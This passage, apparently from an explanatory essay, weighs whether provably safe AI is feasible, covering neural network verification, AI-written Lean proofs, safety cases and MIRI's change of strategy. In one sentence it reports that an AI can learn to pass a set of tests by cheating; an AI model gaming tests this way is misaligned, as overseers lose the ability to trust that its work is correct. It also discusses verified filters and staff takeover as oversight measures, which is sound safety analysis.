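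It is hard to prove that a network meets even an exact specification. One network, trained to resist tiny changes to images, classified 84 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, but the leading verifier could prove that the answer would stay correct under every such change for only 66 per cent. The verifier ran out of time after 1,000 seconds on about 7 per cent of the images.

The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. The winner gave one, and an unfinished prototype gave 955. Verifiers do not yet have to produce proofs that a separate program can check, although Ladner and colleagues want to require this eventually. Many of the methods also assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round their results, so, as with Rowhammer, a proof may not hold on the actual machine.

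A small verified network could act as a filter for a large unverified one. For example, one of the competition's tests uses networks of about 4,000 parameters that recognise when somebody is asking a chatbot whether it is human, or is asking for medical advice. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier tries to prove that the small network gives the right answer for every list within a certain range. Any such proof would not cover a rephrased sentence whose numbers fall outside the range, and the language model that produces the numbers is itself unverified.

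Tegmark has suggested replacing the network with a program that can be proved correct. In *Provably Safe AI*, he described a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method analyzed it and produced a Python program that did the same thing, and his team proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. The proof applies to the program, which can then be used without the network. This works well for addition, which has a short algorithm and an exact definition. Nobody knows whether a general AI's behavior can be written as a program that people could reason about.

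Neural network verification is good evidence that researchers can prove narrow properties of small networks. It is also fairly strong evidence that no one will fully prove today's largest models safe in the next few years. It leaves open whether people could build general AI in a different way that makes proofs easier.

### When proofs become cheap

AI has improved much faster at writing proofs than verifiers have at handling large networks. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described attempts at ten research-level problems and noted that such proofs were hard to check without expert review. By August, OpenAI had machine-checked proofs of the ten Astra results that mathematicians such as Alon were discussing. Each settled or advanced a problem open for at least ten years.

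OpenAI released the proofs in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program can check every step. Quartz (2026) reported that no steps were missing. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the mathematical arguments, and people helped write them up and put them into Lean. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at an existing model's prices. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

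The same abilities should reduce the work of verifying software. The seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years to verify, and Ammann notes that verification has historically scaled poorly to larger systems. She expects AI to change this. Dalrymple adds that a proof checker is useful for training AI because it accepts a program only if the program is correct in every case, whereas an AI can learn to pass a set of tests by cheating.

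All this is strong evidence that people could find the derivation of a safety proof in practice. But a proof checker takes the specification and the world model as given, so it would accept a proof about the heater that never comes on. Ammann writes similarly of ARIA's tools that as proofs become easier, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions.

Suppose people have a 10 per cent chance of writing an adequate specification in time, a 20 per cent chance of building an adequate world model if they do, and a 30 per cent chance of achieving everything else required if they have both. The chance of complete success is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.6 per cent. Even if AI made everything else certain, the chance would rise to only 2 per cent.

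AI may help a little with specifications too. ARIA wants its tools to find unusual cases and hidden assumptions for people to review. An AI could immediately show the heater's maker that the specification allows a heater that never comes on, and the maker would see the mistake. This helps when people can recognise a bad result, but is less useful when they disagree about what they want or would notice a problem only years later.

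The progress that makes proofs easier to produce also brings general AI closer. Suppose researchers have a 1 per cent chance each year of finding an adequate specification, and AI doesn't improve that chance. They have an 18 per cent chance of finding one within twenty years, but if unproven general AI arrives in five years, their chance of finding one before then is 5 per cent. Easier proofs therefore make provably safe general AI more likely to be feasible in practice, but may not make it more likely to be feasible before unproven general AI arrives.

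### Safety cases and MIRI's change of strategy

Developers of advanced AI have increasingly turned to safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have used them for much longer.

In a safety case for the reservoir AI, the engineers might claim that it is safe enough to use for one year. They could support this with a proof about the program that checks the AI's plans, fifty years of rainfall records, and a test showing that staff can take over within ten minutes. A reader could accept all of this evidence and still think the conclusion too optimistic, whereas a reader who accepts the assumptions of a valid proof must also accept its conclusion. But a safety case can include proofs, and it requires people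 to defend the world model openly.

The use of safety cases is very weak evidence against the feasibility of provable safety. A company that wanted to release a model this year would write a safety case even if it expected a full proof to be possible in thirty years. If the chance of companies using safety cases was 95 per cent when no proof was coming in time and 85 per cent when one was, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.9, which would lower a 4 per cent probability of a proof in time to 3.6 per cent.

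MIRI's change of strategy is more informative. In 2013 it cut back on outreach to concentrate on mathematics. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. MIRI's staff knew the theory well and had good reason to want it to work, so their pessimism deserves more weight than most people's.

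MIRI was pessimistic about solving the problem in time. It wanted governments to halt the development of advanced AI, and a halt is most valuable if researchers could use the extra years to solve the problem. So the change of strategy is evidence against feasibility in time, but hardly any against feasibility in practice or in principle. MIRI also based its judgement largely on its own slow progress and the speed of AI development. Someone who has already lowered their estimate for both reasons should lower it further only if they think MIRI's staff know something else that they don't.
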